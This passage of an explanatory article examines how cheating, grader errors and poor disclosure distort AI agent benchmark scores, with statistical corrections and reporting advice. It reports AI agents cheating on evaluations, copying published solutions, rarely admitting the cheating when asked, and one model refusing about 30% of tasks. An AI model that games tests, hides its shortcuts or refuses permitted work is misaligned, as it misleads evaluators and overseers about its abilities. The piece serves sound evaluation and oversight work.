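| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | 0.3% | none reported |
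| SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench | none reported | 4.8% |

These figures are lower limits. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each transcript alongside a list of known problems and information about the intended solution. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if their average rating was at least 5.

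Most of the rates are tiny, but they are shares of all runs, including failed ones. If an agent passed half its runs, 4.8% of all runs would be nearly a tenth of its passes.

Models attempt to cheat more often than they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on security tasks, and all of them attempted to cheat in some runs, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI manually reviews transcripts before publishing capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

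Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

A few such runs can dominate a result if they fall on the most informative tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts:

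| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting estimates robust.

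### When does a score stop supporting a claim about ability?

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a general test they call protocol validity. A score supports a claim about an ability only if agents need that ability to succeed under the benchmark's actual conditions. Those conditions include the tasks, the scoring rule, and the files, tools and feedback available to the agent.

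To decide whether a shortcut has made a score misleading, they look for three links:

1. The benchmark made the shortcut available.
2. The agent used it.
3. The grader gave credit for the result.

If an agent opens a file that contains the answer but never uses it, the score still reflects the agent's own work. Occasionally, though, a flaw in the grader inflates the score even when the agent does nothing to exploit it. One grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

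An agent can undermine a measurement without breaking a rule. Suppose a benchmark includes a research question to test whether agents can derive the answer, and an agent finds the published paper and copies its solution. This would satisfy a user who only wanted the answer, and the score is decent evidence that the agent can find and use published work. But it doesn't show that the agent could have derived the answer itself.

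Shao, Chen and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks, then checked its findings against the saved records. The share of trajectories with a misleading result or similar fault ranged from zero on five benchmarks to about two-thirds on Frontier Science (a set of research questions) and AutoLab's engineering tasks.

The Frontier Science percentage covers only passing runs, of which 331 of 494 were affected. There were 960 attempts in total, so the affected runs were about 34% of all attempts. The AutoLab percentage is based on only 36 trajectories. For five other benchmarks, the researchers audited runs that already looked suspicious, so their percentages don't measure how common the problem is overall. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the audit also missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two original ones.

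Where possible, they measured the effect by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

*G* = *S*_exploit − *S*_intended

On a subset of Frontier Science runs, answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1 and the others averaged 0.403, a difference (*G*) of 0.447. Across the five cases with a suitable comparison, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1. These cases show how large the effect can be, but they are little evidence of its size on the average benchmark.

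Designers can remove many shortcuts by keeping answers and scoring files out of the agent's reach, but tighter restrictions can block legitimate methods. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that some of CAISI's own instructions left out rules it meant to enforce, while others forbade things a human expert would normally do. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting.

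### Correcting for a grader's known errors

Even if the grader sees every run and no agent cheats, the grader will make some mistakes. An evaluator who knows how often can correct the overall score, though not the individual verdicts. The calculation needs two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the probability that the grader passes a correct run. It is another name for recall.
- Specificity is the probability that the grader fails an incorrect run. A specificity of 0.80 means that 20% of incorrect runs get a false pass.

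Let *θ* be the true success rate and *p* the share of runs that the grader passes. Passes come from correct runs that the grader accepts and incorrect runs that it should have rejected:

*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives

*p* = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

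Suppose the grader passes 70% of an airline agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Then

*θ* = (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

To check this, suppose 200 of 300 runs are correct. The grader passes 190 of the correct runs and 20 of the 100 incorrect ones, for a total of 210 passes, or 70%.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

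They also show that the same grader can overstate one agent's score and understate another's. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

which is 0.20/0.25 = 80% for this grader. Below 80%, there are enough incorrect runs for false passes to outnumber false fails, so the observed score is too high. Above 80%, it is too low. The grader also shrinks differences between agents. If one agent is really ten points better than another, it will appear only 7.5 points better.

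### How unequal errors can reverse a ranking

A grader that is better than guessing and makes errors at the same rates for every agent preserves the agents' ranking on average. But error rates may differ between agents. For example, a language-model judge might catch most failures by an agent that reports them and miss many by an agent that always claims success.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both agents below but a different specificity for each:

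| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 65% |
| Grader's specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Observed pass rate | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| Corrected with an average specificity of 0.80 | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Corrected with each agent's own specificity | 70% | 65% |

D appears better because the grader passes 30% of its failures, compared with 10% of C's. Using the average specificity for both agents increases D's false lead from about three points to nearly four.

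Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Two small models answered biology questions that had an answer key, so Fiedler could check a judge's verdicts against it. By the key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Every value in the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure also had Gemma 3 behind.

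Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, PPI++, starts with the success rate in a sample that people have labelled, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real lead. The judge was so poor at grading Gemma's biology answers that no method recovered the right difference.

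These were questions with single answers, but the same problem could easily affect judges of agents' runs.

### When the correction fails

The formula is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. At exactly 1, the grader is as likely to pass an incorrect run as a correct one, and the formula divides by zero. The Claude judge on SkillTV-Bench, which passed most incorrect runs, had a sum of about 1.12. At that sum, an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of about eight points in the corrected one.

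The formula can also give impossible answers. If the grader in the airline example passed only 15% of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate would be −7%. A grader with a specificity of 0.80 should pass about 20% of runs even if the agent never succeeds. A pass rate far below that suggests that the evaluator measured the grader's error rates on runs unlike these.

Error rates also have their own uncertainty because evaluators estimate them from a limited number of labelled runs. Writing *a* for sensitivity and *b* for specificity, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

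[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of graded runs, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect runs that people labelled. Suppose the airline agent attempted 500 separate tasks, and people labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs. The corrected score of 67% then has a 95% interval of about 59% to 74%. The raw score of 70% would have a margin of only four points either way, but it would be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

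Sometimes the data can't settle the question. In one comparison of prompts in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the paper concludes that the result can't support a headline claim.

An evaluator who knows only one of the two error rates can't use the formula without guessing the other. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of unknown specificity that caught about a fifth of the known types of problem in an agent that handles transactions. If such a judge finds no problems, an evaluator can conclude almost nothing about how many there are.

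The correction also assumes that the human labels are right and that the labelled runs are typical of the rest. If an evaluator had measured error rates only on HAL's graded runs, the correction would have missed the Generalist's main problem, which was that half of its runs never reached the grader. A reviewer who sees only a finished patch may also label it correct without knowing that the agent copied it. Better statistics can't fix either problem, so someone has to look at the records.

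### What should accompany a score?

Published papers often leave out the information readers need to spot these errors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

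One auditor scored eight well-known agent benchmark papers and four papers on older benchmarks without agents. The audit covered five kinds of information: the benchmark and grader, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failure. Each item scored 1 if the paper disclosed it, 0.5 if the paper partly disclosed it, and 0 if it was absent.

The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, while the original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the software environment precisely enough for someone to recreate it.

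The sample is small, and a second auditor might have scored some items differently. The audit also measures only disclosure, so a study's score may not reflect its quality. The researchers found omissions rather than false statements, which suggests that evaluation software could solve much of the problem by saving these details automatically.

For the airline agent, a useful report might include the following:

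| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Graded share | The grader scored 495 of 500 runs, and the other five count as failures |
| Grader version | A named model with its version and prompt, and the version of the task data |
| Grader error | Sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80, measured on 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs by this agent |
| Trials | 500 tasks, with one run of each |
| Score and uncertainty | 70% observed and 67% corrected, with a 95% interval of 59% to 74% |
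| Transcripts | People read 100 of the passing runs and found no shortcuts |

Readers can see from the share of runs that were graded that counting the five missing runs as passes would raise the observed score by only one point. They can also see from the number of trials that the test can't measure consistency.

The report should also state what the interval covers. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so one model can be clearly better than another on a particular benchmark without being clearly better at that kind of task. The airline mainly cares about the second kind because its future customers won't make the same 500 requests.

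Reviewing a random sample of transcripts can miss cheating. If reviewers find no cheating in 100 randomly chosen passing attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and most of the cheating rates CAISI found were well below that. CAISI therefore recommends using language models to search all the transcripts and having people check what the models flag.

Reviewers should read the transcripts of failed runs as well. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review of 6,390 transcripts in which one model had refused about 30% of the tasks. A pass rate alone would make those refusals look like a lack of ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks and concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated leading agents'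 pass^5 by nearly 50%.

Kirgis and colleagues want the logs to include what the grader received, the rubric it used and the decision it made. Liu would also label every action as coming from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. Without these labels, a reviewer could read every HAL transcript carefully and still mistake the grader's solution for the agent's.

Publishing all the transcripts lets outsiders find errors, as Liu did, but it can also reveal the tasks and answers to future agents. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset and keeping the rest private. If that isn't possible, evaluators can still describe how they ran the agents and reviewed the transcripts.
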